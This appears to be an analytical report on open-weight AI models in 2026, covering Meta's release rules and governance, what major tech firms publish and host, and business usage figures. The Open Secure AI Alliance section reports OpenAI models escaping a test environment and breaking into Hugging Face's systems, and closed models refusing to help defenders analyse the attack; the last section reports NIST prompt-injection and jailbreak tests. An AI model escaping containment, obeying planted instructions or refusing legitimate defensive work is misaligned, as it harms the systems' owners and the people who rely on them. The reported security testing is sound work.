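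In the essay, Zuckerberg also proposes that developers give the government copies of new models during training and lend it engineers to fix weaknesses in critical systems. He prefers this to a fixed review before release because he thinks the United States could lose its lead if releases were delayed by even a month. He does not propose giving the government the power to stop a release.

### Who decides whether Meta publishes a model

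Meta has its own written rules for withholding a model. The version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* that it introduced with Muse Spark in April 2026 covers three dangers: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI. For each, Meta describes threat scenarios, such as a small group with modest skills carrying out complex biological laboratory work. It then tests whether the model could "substantially contribute" to any of these scenarios, usually before adding safeguards.

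Meta rates a model "moderate or lower" if releasing it could not contribute substantially to an attack, and may then release it. If release could contribute substantially, Meta rates the model "high" and promises to hold it back until safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. Meta rates a model "critical" if merely continuing to develop it could contribute substantially, or if its release would uniquely enable an attack and Meta cannot reduce that risk in the planned form of release. Meta then promises to continue development only if it can keep the risk acceptable.

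Meta can police how people use a model it hosts, but not one they have downloaded. Under these rules, a model could therefore be safe enough to sell as a service but too dangerous to release as open weights, which would be a good reason to keep Muse Wonder closed. But by late October, according to Kitson, Meta had published no performance data on Wonder, so outsiders could not tell whether it came close to a threshold.

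For several of the cyber scenarios, Meta compares the attack with what would be possible without frontier AI. This is a stricter test than the one companies usually use to defend open weights, which is how much a release adds to the models already available.

Under the framework, Meta's Chief AI Officer, Wang, approves releases with the support of a Director of Alignment and Risk, so the person who runs the laboratory also decides whether its models are safe enough. In the August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta was giving its "independent board of directors" the power to approve the safety criteria and to review whether each release meets them. This is the board Meta already had, though Patience describes it as a new independent board structure. Its oversight would constrain Wang much more than Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of the votes that elect the directors.

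Muse Spark Open was an early test of these promises. In April Meta had promised to publish a safety report with each frontier release, and to update it promptly when a closed model became open. In October it published the weights first, with detailed results but without the full report. It also cited a newer document, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and said that the model met the thresholds for release. The announcement does not mention the board, which may well have reviewed the model, but readers have no way to know. Releasing the weights before the full report matters because if the report revealed a serious problem, it would be too late to stop people from downloading the model.

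### Why Meta reopened

Some analysts say Meta opened models to meet customers' needs. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* argues that the cost of running AI had surged and that businesses wanted control of their models. Patience sees open models as a way to get Meta's AI onto hardware that Meta does not own, and Meta's work with Apple on both open models supports his view. These are good reasons to have open models, but neither explains why Meta launched version 1.2 closed and five days later promised to open it, since customers' needs did not change in that time.

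The political explanation fits the timing better. In *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, published in the *Wall Street Journal* on 28 July, Zuckerberg (2026) had argued that Washington should help American open models, and Meta backed the industry's letter in support of open weights that same month. This argument would have sounded odd from a company whose best recent models were all closed. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* dismisses the essay as a vision that is good mainly for Meta. That criticism is largely fair, though a policy that benefits Meta could still be right.

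European law is a less likely motive. Kitson links the October release to the EU's exemption for open-source models, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A model whose licence has commercial limits is also hard to call open source. Meta has also refused to sign the EU's code of practice for AI developers.

Competition explains which models Meta opens. Zuckerberg wrote in August that even a two-month lead over rivals is "incredibly valuable". Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 about ten weeks after launching it, when it already had a better model, 1.3, to sell. The extra safety training may account for some of the delay, but waiting also meant that Meta gave up little income by publishing. In 2024 Meta published the weights of its best model, whereas now it publishes a small model's weights immediately and a large model's after a better one has replaced it.

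## What have Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Nvidia released and hosted?

Meta has no cloud to sell, so when a business rents machines to run one of Meta's open models, most of the money goes to other companies. Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out the machines, Nvidia makes many of the chips in them, and IBM sells software and support to the firms that use them. All five offer customers open-weight models, but they differ widely in how much they have published themselves. Amazon, which runs one of the largest clouds, has published the least.

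### Microsoft

Microsoft's longest-running open family is Phi, a series of small language models that its researchers started in 2023. Phi-4, from December 2024, has 14 billion parameters, and Phi-4-mini has 3.8 billion. Both carry the MIT licence, as does Fara-7B, a small model from November 2025 that operates a web browser. The largest model Microsoft has opened is MAI-DS-R1, a retrained version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters. systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)* describes it as the main exception in the mostly closed MAI (Microsoft AI) family.

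All of these models rely heavily on another company's work. Microsoft built Fara-7B on Alibaba's Qwen, and it distilled the Phi models from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, according to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*. By contrast, Microsoft advertised its paid MAI models, launched in June 2026, as trained from scratch with "zero distillation", Windows Central's *Microsoft launches seven in‑house AI models to cut developer costs* reports.

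Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI explains much of this. Microsoft invested about $13 billion in OpenAI. After a restructuring in October 2025, it held roughly 27 per cent of the company, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. For years, Azure was the only large cloud that sold OpenAI's closed models. That ended in April 2026, when the two companies made Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models non-exclusive and allowed OpenAI to sell through any cloud. Microsoft then needed other ways to attract customers to Azure, as well as models that did not depend on OpenAI.

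Microsoft Foundry is the catalogue through which Azure customers find and run models. By late 2025 it listed more than 11,000, most of them open-weight models from other developers, along with closed ones such as Anthropic's Claude. For a selected group of models that Microsoft sells directly, customers get a single licence, bill and support desk, and can move reserved capacity between models, according to Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash* (2026). The catalogue also brings customers to other paid services. In *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*, Brady (2026) describes November 2026 updates to agents, training and governance as well as models.

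Microsoft seems to want customers to choose its own models over its partners', probably because it keeps more of each dollar when they do. In November 2026 it released seven more MAI models and set their prices against those of its partners. According to Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), MAI Code 2 reaches 98 per cent of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40 per cent of the price, though Microsoft chose the comparison.

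In the same month, Microsoft introduced MAI Licensed Weights, an offer halfway between a closed model and an open one. A business can customise a leading MAI model and run the result in its own Azure account, but Microsoft does not publish the weights (Maldonado, 2026, *MAI Licensed Weights, los modelos de Microsoft en tu Azure*). The licence allows the model to run only in Azure (Dobler, 2026, *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen*), so the customer cannot take a model fitted to its own data to a cheaper host.

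MAI Code 1.1 Flash, a coding model, is harder to classify. Microsoft released it for download in October 2026, compressed to three bits per weight. Its 138 billion parameters take up about 52 gigabytes, and Microsoft recommends a machine with more than 120 gigabytes of memory, which few developers own. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* (2026) announced the download without naming a licence. In August, Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash Model Card* (2026) had listed only the terms of the products that contain the model, so a business may not have the right to host or resell it as it could Phi-4. The release still helps Microsoft, because when GitHub Copilot, its paid coding assistant, sends a task to the copy on a developer's own machine, Microsoft supplies no computing and the developer pays no usage charge.

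### Google

Google releases open-weight models under the name Gemma and keeps its Gemini models closed. It released Gemma 4 in four sizes in April 2026. The two smallest run on phones without an internet connection and use the equivalent of about 2 billion and 4 billion parameters. The larger two, with 26 billion and 31 billion parameters, each fit on a single 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100 chip, according to Google's launch announcement, *Gemma 4*. The day before the release, the 31-billion-parameter model ranked third among open models in Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes.

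Gemma 4 was the first Gemma release under the Apache 2.0 licence, and earlier versions came under Google's own, more restrictive terms, as The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing* notes. Under the old terms, anyone who passed on a Gemma model had to pass on Google's list of prohibited uses with it. Google could also restrict uses that it believed broke the rules, and a model trained to imitate Gemma from its outputs counted as a derivative.

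Google's terms for Gemma 3 also apply to models built from it. Nvidia made Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, which screens text and images for harmful content, by fine-tuning a small Gemma 3 model. Nvidia publishes its own work under the permissive OpenMDW licence, but a company that uses the filter must also comply with Google's terms and prohibited-use policy, according to Nvidia's *LLM Info*. A developer who starts from Gemma 4 avoids these additional terms.

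Google attributed the licence change to feedback from developers, but they had already downloaded Gemma more than 400 million times under the old terms, so the restrictions cannot have deterred most of them. Competition probably mattered too, since by April 2026 OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral were all offering good models under Apache 2.0. *Google launches truly open source Gemma 4* describes the change as a move from "open weights" to "open source". The new licence is open source, but the Open Source Initiative's definition for AI requires more than a licence.

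In a second post, also called *Gemma 4* (2026), Google calls open technology "good for our company" and cites Android as a precedent. The comparison fits because Google lets phone makers use Android's code for free and earns money from the searches and app sales that follow. Gemma also leads developers back to Android, because apps they prototype on the two small models will work with Gemini Nano 4, the closed model Google builds into phones.

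Business customers can run Gemma on their own machines or pay Google to run it. Google Cloud offered Gemma 4 on the day of its release, according to Seroter (2026) in *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud*. Customers can rent Google's AI chips, called TPUs, or use a "sovereign" cloud for organisations with strict rules about where their data may go. Google also tuned Gemma 4 for Nvidia and AMD chips, and any competing cloud may host the model. The flagship Gemini models remain closed, and Google charges for them by subscription and by use.

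### Amazon

Amazon mostly sells access to other companies' models. It does this through Amazon Bedrock, which opened to all customers in September 2023. Developers can switch an application between models from Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, Amazon itself and others without rewriting it, and keep the same security settings and a single monthly bill. Businesses that want more control can use SageMaker, an older Amazon service, to run a model on machines reserved for them.

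In December 2025 Amazon added 18 open-weight models to Bedrock at once, including Gemma 3 from Google, a rival cloud provider.

Amazon introduced its own language models, the Nova family, in December 2024. It keeps their weights closed because other developers' free models already bring it computing work, so opening Nova would add little and Amazon would lose the fees. It has published weights for more specialized models, such as the Chronos models for forecasting sales and other time series. It also offers Nova Forge, announced in December 2025, which is similar to Microsoft's licensed weights. Customers start from a partly trained Nova model, mix their own data into the rest of the training, and run the result on Bedrock.

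Amazon has also invested heavily in developers that mostly sell closed models. In February 2026 it announced an investment of up to $50 billion in OpenAI. By November 2024 it had already committed $8 billion to Anthropic, which agreed to make Amazon its main training partner and to use Trainium, the chip Amazon designs as an alternative to Nvidia's. When a business uses Claude on Bedrock, Amazon earns hosting revenue, its shares in Anthropic may rise in value, and it gains a demanding customer for its chips. An open-weight model on Bedrock brings in only hosting revenue, but Amazon doesn't have to share that with the developer if the licence is permissive.

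This may be why Amazon has been friendly to open weights without leading the campaign for them. It supports open models as products it can sell, but has little reason to want them to displace the closed models of companies it has backed.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss on other companies' clouds

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open language models since GPT-2 in 2019. They have 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, and the larger one runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip because OpenAI stores most of its weights in about four bits each. Both carry the Apache 2.0 licence. (OpenAI also tested how far someone could fine-tune the larger model for harm before it released the weights.)

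When OpenAI released its two open-weight models under the Apache 2.0 licence, its agreement with Microsoft kept its closed models off Amazon's cloud. The licence lets anyone host the open models, so Amazon put both on Bedrock and SageMaker the same day, and its customers could get an OpenAI model there for the first time. Microsoft, Databricks and Snowflake offered them too. OpenAI receives no fee from these hosts under the licence, but it gained a way to reach businesses that had settled on Amazon or could not send their data to an outside service.

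OpenAI gave up little in exchange. It said the larger model performed nearly as well as o4-mini, a small paid model that was already four months old, and it launched GPT-5 two days later. In 2026, Meta similarly published Muse Spark 1.2 after it had version 1.3 to sell.

OpenAI may not have been entirely free to release open-weight models on its own. Its October 2025 agreement with Microsoft allowed it to release those that met certain capability criteria, which suggests that its right to do so had been in doubt. The April 2026 change reduced the commercial value of gpt-oss because OpenAI could now sell its closed models directly through Amazon. gpt-oss still reaches customers who want to keep the model on their own machines.

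### IBM

IBM's Granite models are small, and IBM markets them mainly as trustworthy. Granite 4.0, released in October 2025 under the Apache 2.0 license, ranges from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. The largest model uses only 9 billion parameters for each token, and IBM designed the family to need little memory on long documents. Typical uses are extracting data from forms, searching company records and handling routine steps in a larger system. Few people would pick Granite for the hardest reasoning problems. IBM has no closed flagship model to protect from free competitors.

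IBM's Granite models are free to download, but IBM charges for legal protection. If a customer runs Granite on watsonx.ai, IBM's AI platform, IBM promises to cover third-party intellectual-property claims over the model's output, with no upper limit. The promise doesn't cover copies that customers download and run themselves, so cautious buyers have a reason to pay for the hosted version.

IBM also obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and cryptographically signs the model files so that customers can check that nobody has altered them. Auditors who apply the standard examine how an organisation assigns responsibility, assesses risks and keeps records while developing AI, but they don't certify that a model gives correct or safe answers. The certificate may still be useful to a purchasing department, because a supplier can use it to answer some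 of the questions on a standard supplier form.

Red Hat, which IBM bought in 2019 for $34 billion, has long used a version of the same business model. It became known for selling support subscriptions for Linux, a free operating system. It now sells a similar subscription for running AI models, including Granite and other developers' models, on a customer's own servers or in any large cloud. IBM therefore earns money even when the customer doesn't use IBM's cloud, which is much smaller than Amazon's or Microsoft's.

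In December 2023 IBM and Meta founded the AI Alliance, a group of more than 50 organisations that promotes open AI development. Its founding members included the chip makers AMD and Intel, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation and several universities. They planned shared tests, software and training, and intended to make the case for open AI to governments. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia were not among them, so the alliance looked at the time like a coalition of companies that were behind in AI or in AI chips. Members did not have to publish weights, and Meta kept its best models closed for most of 2026.

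### Nvidia

Nvidia has published more than any of the others. It launched the Nemotron 3 family in December 2025 with training datasets and training environments as well as weights, according to its press release, Nvidia (2025). The family grew over the following year:

| Model | Released | Parameters (used per token) | Intended work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | 30 billion (3 billion) | Specialised subtasks |
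| Nemotron 3 Super | March 2026 | 120 billion (12 billion) | Coordinating several agents |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 550 billion (55 billion) | Long planning and hard reasoning |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | August 2026 | 30 billion (3 billion) | Fast, cheap routine steps |

In October Nvidia added two more models, Bolt and Super VL, the second of which handles images as well as text (Briski, 2026, *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*). Bolt has 74 billion parameters and uses 9 billion at a time, according to the name of Unsloth's compressed version for personal computers, *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*.

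*Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* reports that Ultra was the highest-scoring American open-weight model in one widely used index when it came out. Hosts charged a median of $2.60 per million output tokens for it, roughly a tenth or less of what the leading closed models cost. In October, Meta claimed the American lead for Muse Spark Open. Nvidia's answer, Nemotron 4, is not out yet, but a 1 December press release (Nvidia, 2026) said the first model, Nemotron 4 Super, is due in early 2027. A larger one may follow, since BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026) relayed a report in August that the company was working on a model of that size.

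Nvidia switched to the OpenMDW licence with Ultra and uses it for the 3.5 models, but left Nano and Super under an older Nvidia licence. Other models have different terms, and a few forbid commercial use, so a company has to check the exact model it plans to install. One Nvidia product page calls Nemotron "truly open source". *LLM Info*, another Nvidia document, corrects this, because the Open Source Initiative has approved neither of the two main licences and the pre-training data has strict conditions.

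That data is the most unusual part of Nvidia's releases. Nvidia has published more than 10 trillion tokens of pre-training text, about 50 million examples for post-training, and 55 environments in which a model can practise tasks and receive scores. It says this lets customers adapt a model without Nvidia's help, researchers reproduce results, and regulated firms see what went into the model. Nvidia also argues that a business can save money by using a strong model for planning and a cheap one for routine steps, because an AI agent that works for hours makes thousands of calls to a model, most of them routine. Constellation Research summed up Nvidia's plan in 2025 as letting developers mix open models with proprietary ones to control costs.

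The terms for the pre-training text undercut one of these reasons. Users may use the text only to train their own AI systems, may not share it, and must delete every copy if Nvidia ends the agreement, which it can do with 30 days' notice. Read literally, these terms would stop a hospital or an outside auditor from searching the text just to find out what it contains. The post-training data is much less restricted, and most of it allows commercial use and redistribution with credit.

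Nvidia also releases models to sell more chips, a motive it states less often. A company needs more chips to retrain a model on its own data than to run a finished one, and published data and recipes make retraining much easier. The format of the weights also favours Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia trained Super and Ultra in NVFP4, its own four-bit number format, and one such file runs on three generations of its chips. Nvidia publishes other formats too, and volunteers convert many of the models for other machines, so Nvidia's hardware is convenient but not required.

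Customers can run Nemotron's weights in production for free, or buy them as a packaged and supported product called NIM. NIM requires a software licence that costs $4,500 per chip per year on a customer's own machines. In the cloud, the licence costs $1 per chip-hour on top of the rent, so licensing by the year would be cheaper for a chip used more than 4,500 hours a year, or about half the time. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also Nvidia customers, all offer Nemotron, as do more than a dozen smaller hosts, most of which buy Nvidia's chips to run it.

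### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, three days after the industry letter in support of open weights. Earlier that month, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Closed models refused Hugging Face's requests to analyse the attack because the material looked dangerous. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines to examine more than 17,000 actions from the attack, according to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*.

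In that founding statement, Nvidia argues that defenders need strong models they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. It asks governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and to avoid blanket restrictions, but accepts that the world needs closed models too. The Hugging Face case is evidence that defenders need such models. It is weaker evidence for the policy Nvidia requests, because closed developers could also have solved the problem by refusing verified defenders less often. The case was probably also a little awkward for a group that wants American leadership in open models, since the model that helped was Chinese.

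The alliance's members have mostly contributed software that surrounds a model. Nvidia published NOOA, a research framework that makes it easier to test and trace what an agent does, which the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) highlighted when the foundation joined. Microsoft contributed tools for attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses. Amazon joined on 4 August with Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, and Cedar, a language for writing rules about what an agent may do. Neither is a model, so a company can evidently belong to the alliance and keep its best weights closed.

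By then the alliance had more than 120 members, and some of them had drafted SAFE, a scheme for sharing information about security failures. Companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence. The scheme would warn those affected, look for recurring failures and publish advice, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Aviation has benefited greatly from this kind of reporting. SAFE was still a proposal open for comment, and its value will depend on whether companies report failures that embarrass them.

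The membership shows how much the politics had changed since 2023. Microsoft and Nvidia did not join the AI Alliance when it was founded, but they now belonged to the same group as IBM, Red Hat and Amazon. Nvidia's list of partners does not include Google, Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic, though all but Anthropic signed the July letter.

The alliance also helps Nvidia's sales, at least slightly. In December Nvidia announced Model Risk Bench, a set of tests for weaknesses such as bias and poor data protection, with contributions from Microsoft and alliance members. After testing and retraining a model, a business can deploy it through NIM, which requires a paid Nvidia licence.

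### Databricks and Snowflake

Databricks and Snowflake both tried to become developers of large open models in the spring of 2024. Databricks released DBRX, with 132 billion parameters, under its own licence, which resembled Meta's. Snowflake released Arctic, with 480 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0. Meta published Llama 3 within a month of DBRX, and interest in both models faded quickly. Neither company appears to have trained a general-purpose successor on that scale. Snowflake has continued to publish smaller specialised models for searching documents and turning questions into database queries. Databricks is now among the partners helping Nvidia develop Nemotron 4, according to *英伟达发布 Nemotron 4 Super 开源模型* (杨, 2026). Both companies sell access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others on the platforms where customers store their data.

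| Company | Open line | Licence | Closed line | Main source of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Phi-4, Fara-7B, MAI-DS-R1 | MIT | Most MAI models | Cloud services and business software |
| Google | Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | Gemini | Advertising |
| Amazon | Specialised models such as Chronos | Apache 2.0 | Nova | Retail sales, with most of the profit from the cloud |
| IBM | Granite 4.0 | Apache 2.0 | No comparable flagship | Software and consulting |
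| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | OpenMDW for Ultra and the 3.5 models, Nvidia's own licences for others | No comparable flagship | Chips and systems for data centres |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 | GPT models | Subscriptions and API fees |
| Databricks | DBRX (2024, no clear successor) | Databricks' own | None of note | Data platform |
| Snowflake | Arctic (2024) and smaller specialised models | Mostly Apache 2.0 | None of note | Data platform |

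## How much do business customers use open-weight models?

US businesses spent only about 4 per cent of their AI model budgets on open-weight models in September 2026, though those models processed about 19 per cent of the tokens those businesses used. On OpenRouter, a service popular with software developers, open-weight models have processed more than two-thirds of the tokens in 2026. The figures differ mainly because they cover different customers and because the first measures spending while the others measure tokens.

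### What businesses pay for

The 4 and 19 per cent figures are estimates from *2026* (2026), an annual report by the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures. For the report, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed about 400 US decision-makers between 8 and 26 September. They controlled more than $4 billion of AI spending, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). Menlo combined their answers with other data, as 凤凰网's *美国AI风投报告，前三名全是中国模型* (2026) reports.

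A year earlier, open models had a smaller share of tokens (11 per cent) but a larger share of spending (6 per cent), 岳 (2026) reports in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. Their average price then fell by about 70 per cent, to $0.13 per million tokens, while closed models cost about $0.70. At those prices, 19 per cent of the tokens comes to about 4 per cent of the money:

(19 × 0.13) / (19 × 0.13 + 81 × 0.70) ≈ 4.2%

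The spending share probably understates use, because a business that runs free weights on its own servers pays nobody for the model.

Menlo estimates that Anthropic has 55 per cent of business spending on model APIs, OpenAI 31 per cent and Google 9 per cent, which leaves 5 per cent for everyone else. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, whose models are closed, so it has some interest in a low figure for open models. But open models also account for about 4 per cent of revenue in OpenRouter's own 2025 data, described below.

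Chinese models accounted for 89 per cent of US businesses' spending on open models. Moonshot's Kimi alone had 61 per cent, followed by DeepSeek with 15, Zhipu's GLM with 11 and Alibaba's Qwen with 3. Meta's Llama had 7 per cent. Gemma, Nemotron, Granite, gpt-oss and all other Western open models together had about 4 per cent.

Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, measures how many firms pay for a service instead of how much they spend. Model-serving platforms give companies access to open models. In July 2026, 6.1 per cent of Ramp's customers with any AI spending paid for one of these platforms, up from 4.5 per cent in January, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). Ramp's measure probably misses firms that use open models through Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry, because they pay the cloud company.

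### What developers send through OpenRouter

OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of open and closed models through a single interface. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) analysed OpenRouter's daily data from May to September 2025 and found that open models averaged 21 per cent of tokens and 4 per cent of revenue.

The token split has since reversed. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* reports that open-weight models had 69.1 per cent of the tokens from named models in a 2026 snapshot. OpenRouter's volume grew from about 7 trillion tokens a week in November 2025 to 210 trillion a year later. One DeepSeek model processed 65 trillion of those, or 31 per cent, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*.

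Much of the growth came from agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human help. They now account for 80 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens, by Menlo's count, so a few companies can noticeably change models' shares of the platform's tokens by moving their agents to a cheap model. Asplund estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that OpenRouter's income per token fell by about 60 per cent between March and July 2026 as cheap Chinese models spread.

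The OpenRouter figures leave out any use of models that businesses buy directly from a developer or cloud company, or run themselves. Yicai Global's weekly comparison gives 111 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19 trillion for American ones, but those sums appear to cover only the nine most-used models. The other 80 trillion tokens could have gone through models from either country. Some Chinese models are also not open-weight, so the Chinese share of tokens is not the same as the open-weight share.

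### Downloads

In a study by MIT and Hugging Face, Chinese developers accounted for 17 per cent of downloads of new open models over a year and American developers for 15.8 per cent. It was the first time Chinese developers had led. VC Cafe's *Why Open Source AI From China Is Eating Silicon Valley's Lunch* (2025) cites the study from the *Financial Times*.

Downloads are a poor measure of use. A cloud company can download a model once and serve thousands of customers with it, while an automated test may download the same file every night. Qwen had passed 1 billion downloads by January 2026, according to BestHub's *Chinese LLMs Surge Ahead*, but it accounts for only 3 per cent of US business spending on open models. Many Qwen models are small enough for customers to run on their own machines without paying a provider.

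| Source | What it counts | Period | Open-weight share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | US businesses' tokens | September 2026 | 19% |
| Menlo Ventures | US businesses' spending on models | September 2026 | 4% |
| Nagle and Yue | OpenRouter tokens | May–September 2025 | 21% |
| Nagle and Yue | OpenRouter revenue | May–September 2025 | 4% |
| Tunguz | OpenRouter tokens from named models | 2026 | 69% |

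In 2025, open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter was about twice as high as Menlo's estimate for US businesses. By 2026 it was more than three times as high. OpenRouter attracts people who like to compare models, so its data may be an early sign of what developers will use, but it is a bad guide to what the average company uses.

### The 63 per cent and 80 per cent claims

News articles often repeat that Chinese models account for about 63 per cent of the tokens US companies use on OpenRouter. The claim goes back at least to a July 2026 post on X in which The Kobeissi Letter, a market commentator, cited OpenRouter data. According to Benzinga's *Chinese AI Models Overtake US Rivals*, the post gave 58 per cent as the record and added that the share had "briefly reached 63%" in the first week of July. The two figures are consistent only if they cover periods of different lengths.

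According to Quartz, CNBC had reported on 7 July that the weekly share since February had peaked at a much lower 46 per cent. Either the share jumped that month or the two sources counted differently. Bloomberg later put it at roughly 60 per cent, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). Chinese models therefore probably had a majority for part of the summer, although the 63 per cent figure was a brief peak on one platform.

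That platform is also a small part of the market. Nagle and Yue estimated that it handled just under 1 per cent of the world market in 2025. Even after its growth, OpenRouter processes around 900 trillion tokens a month, while Menlo's figures imply roughly 15,000 trillion for the businesses it covers. Chinese open models receive about 3.6 per cent of what US businesses spend on models (89 per cent of 4 per cent).

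The claim that 80 per cent of US AI start-ups use Chinese open models comes from a remark by Martin Casado, a partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), rather than a survey. He told *The Economist* in August 2025 that start-ups pitching to his firm had about an 80 per cent chance of using one. a16z's *Asserting American leadership in open source AI* later applied the number to a narrower group, saying that 80 per cent of developers already building with open-source tools use Chinese ones. If, hypothetically, a quarter of start-ups built on open models, 80 per cent of those would be only 20 per cent of all start-ups. By July 2026, eWeek was attributing the number to research on developers worldwide.

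### Do customers overlook cheaper models?

Nagle and Yue also tested whether price and quality explain why people choose closed models. In summer 2025, open models cost a usage-weighted average of $0.23 per million tokens, compared with $1.86 for closed models. Open models scored about 90 per cent as high as closed ones on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Sixteen companies competed to host DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while GPT-5 was available only from OpenAI and Microsoft.

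Nagle and Yue then compared open and closed models after adjusting for price and benchmark scores. In July 2025, open models received an estimated 63 to 88 per cent fewer tokens than comparable closed ones, though the difference was not statistically significant in every version of the estimate. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 75 per cent on GPQA, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67 per cent. Qwen also did better on a coding test and cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1 was used far more.

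To estimate what this costs customers, they simulated a switch. Whenever an open model was both cheaper and higher-scoring than a closed one, they moved all of the closed model's traffic to it. Spending on OpenRouter fell by 57 to 80 per cent, depending on the benchmark and on how they chose the replacement, with a median of 70.6 per cent. They applied that to a world market of $35.1 billion in 2025:

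0.706 × $35.1 billion ≈ $24.8 billion a year

The $24.8 billion is much less certain than the data behind it. It assumes that the whole market resembles OpenRouter and that benchmarks capture everything customers care about. It also leaves out the cost of switching. Some of the savings don't even require an open model, because newer closed models were also cheaper and better than some popular older ones. Nagle and Yue acknowledge all this, and say they cannot tell how much of the pattern reflects good reasons and how much reflects habit or ignorance. (Nagle is also chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software.)

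The later rise of open models on OpenRouter suggests that some customers had been slow to switch. But the models also improved, and agents made price more important, so the rise doesn't show that customers were wrong to stay with closed models in 2025.

### How far behind are open models?

The best open models trail the best closed ones by months. Nagle and Yue found that an open model took an average of 27 weeks to match the leading closed model on GPQA in the first half of 2024, and 13 weeks a year later. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. In June 2026 the gap on that index was about four months and had held steady since the start of the year, according to *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and closed developers have released stronger models since, so the gap may have changed.

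Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports a larger estimate from experts, who put Chinese models six to twelve months behind. Tunguz writes that ratings based on users' votes showed open and closed models close together for nearly a year after DeepSeek released R1, until GPT-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 pulled ahead in 2026. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that public benchmarks miss many of the most impressive improvements in closed models. If so, the four-month figure is too low for difficult work.

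A gap of a few months matters little to a company that uses a model to sort invoices, since last spring's best model may be more than good enough. It matters more for long coding projects, where a model that fails halfway wastes an engineer's time as well as tokens. This difference may help explain why open models do a large share of the work but account for a small share of the spending.

### Why businesses switch, and why they don't

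Companies most readily cite price as their reason for using open-weight models. Lindy, an American start-up that sells AI assistants, moved all its traffic from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek-V4 in June 2026. Its founder told Michigan Public that Anthropic's bill had exceeded the payroll for more than two dozen employees and that DeepSeek was "just 10x cheaper". Airbnb's chief executive has called Qwen "fast and cheap", eWeek reports, and DoorDash uses Chinese models too. These technology companies have engineers who can switch models, so they may not be typical.

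Control over data is another attraction. Jeff Watkins, the consultant ITPro interviewed, says open weights appeal especially to regulated industries, which also want predictable costs.

Menlo's report also says that open-weight models let businesses train a model further and depend less on the leading AI companies. Few businesses have done such training so far. According to 观察者网, 10 per cent of AI developers did it in 2026, up from 6 per cent in 2025, and 91 per cent of those relied on an outside partner. One exception is Cursor, an American coding-tool company that built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5.

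Switching is a serious obstacle for a company that has built its product around one closed model. Nagle told Eastwood that moving may save money eventually but is costly at first (*AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*). Some customers also want the accountability of an established supplier, which a small host may not offer.

Security reviews also take time. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) advises companies to check where the model runs, what the licence permits and what software comes with the weights. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology planted malicious instructions in agents' tasks, as an attacker might, agents running on the safest of its DeepSeek test models obeyed about 12 times as often as agents running on American ones. In a separate test using a jailbreak, a prompt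 designed to get around safeguards, a DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The results apply only to the versions tested, but they give cautious buyers a reason to test a model before switching to it. Possible US restrictions on Chinese models are another deterrent.

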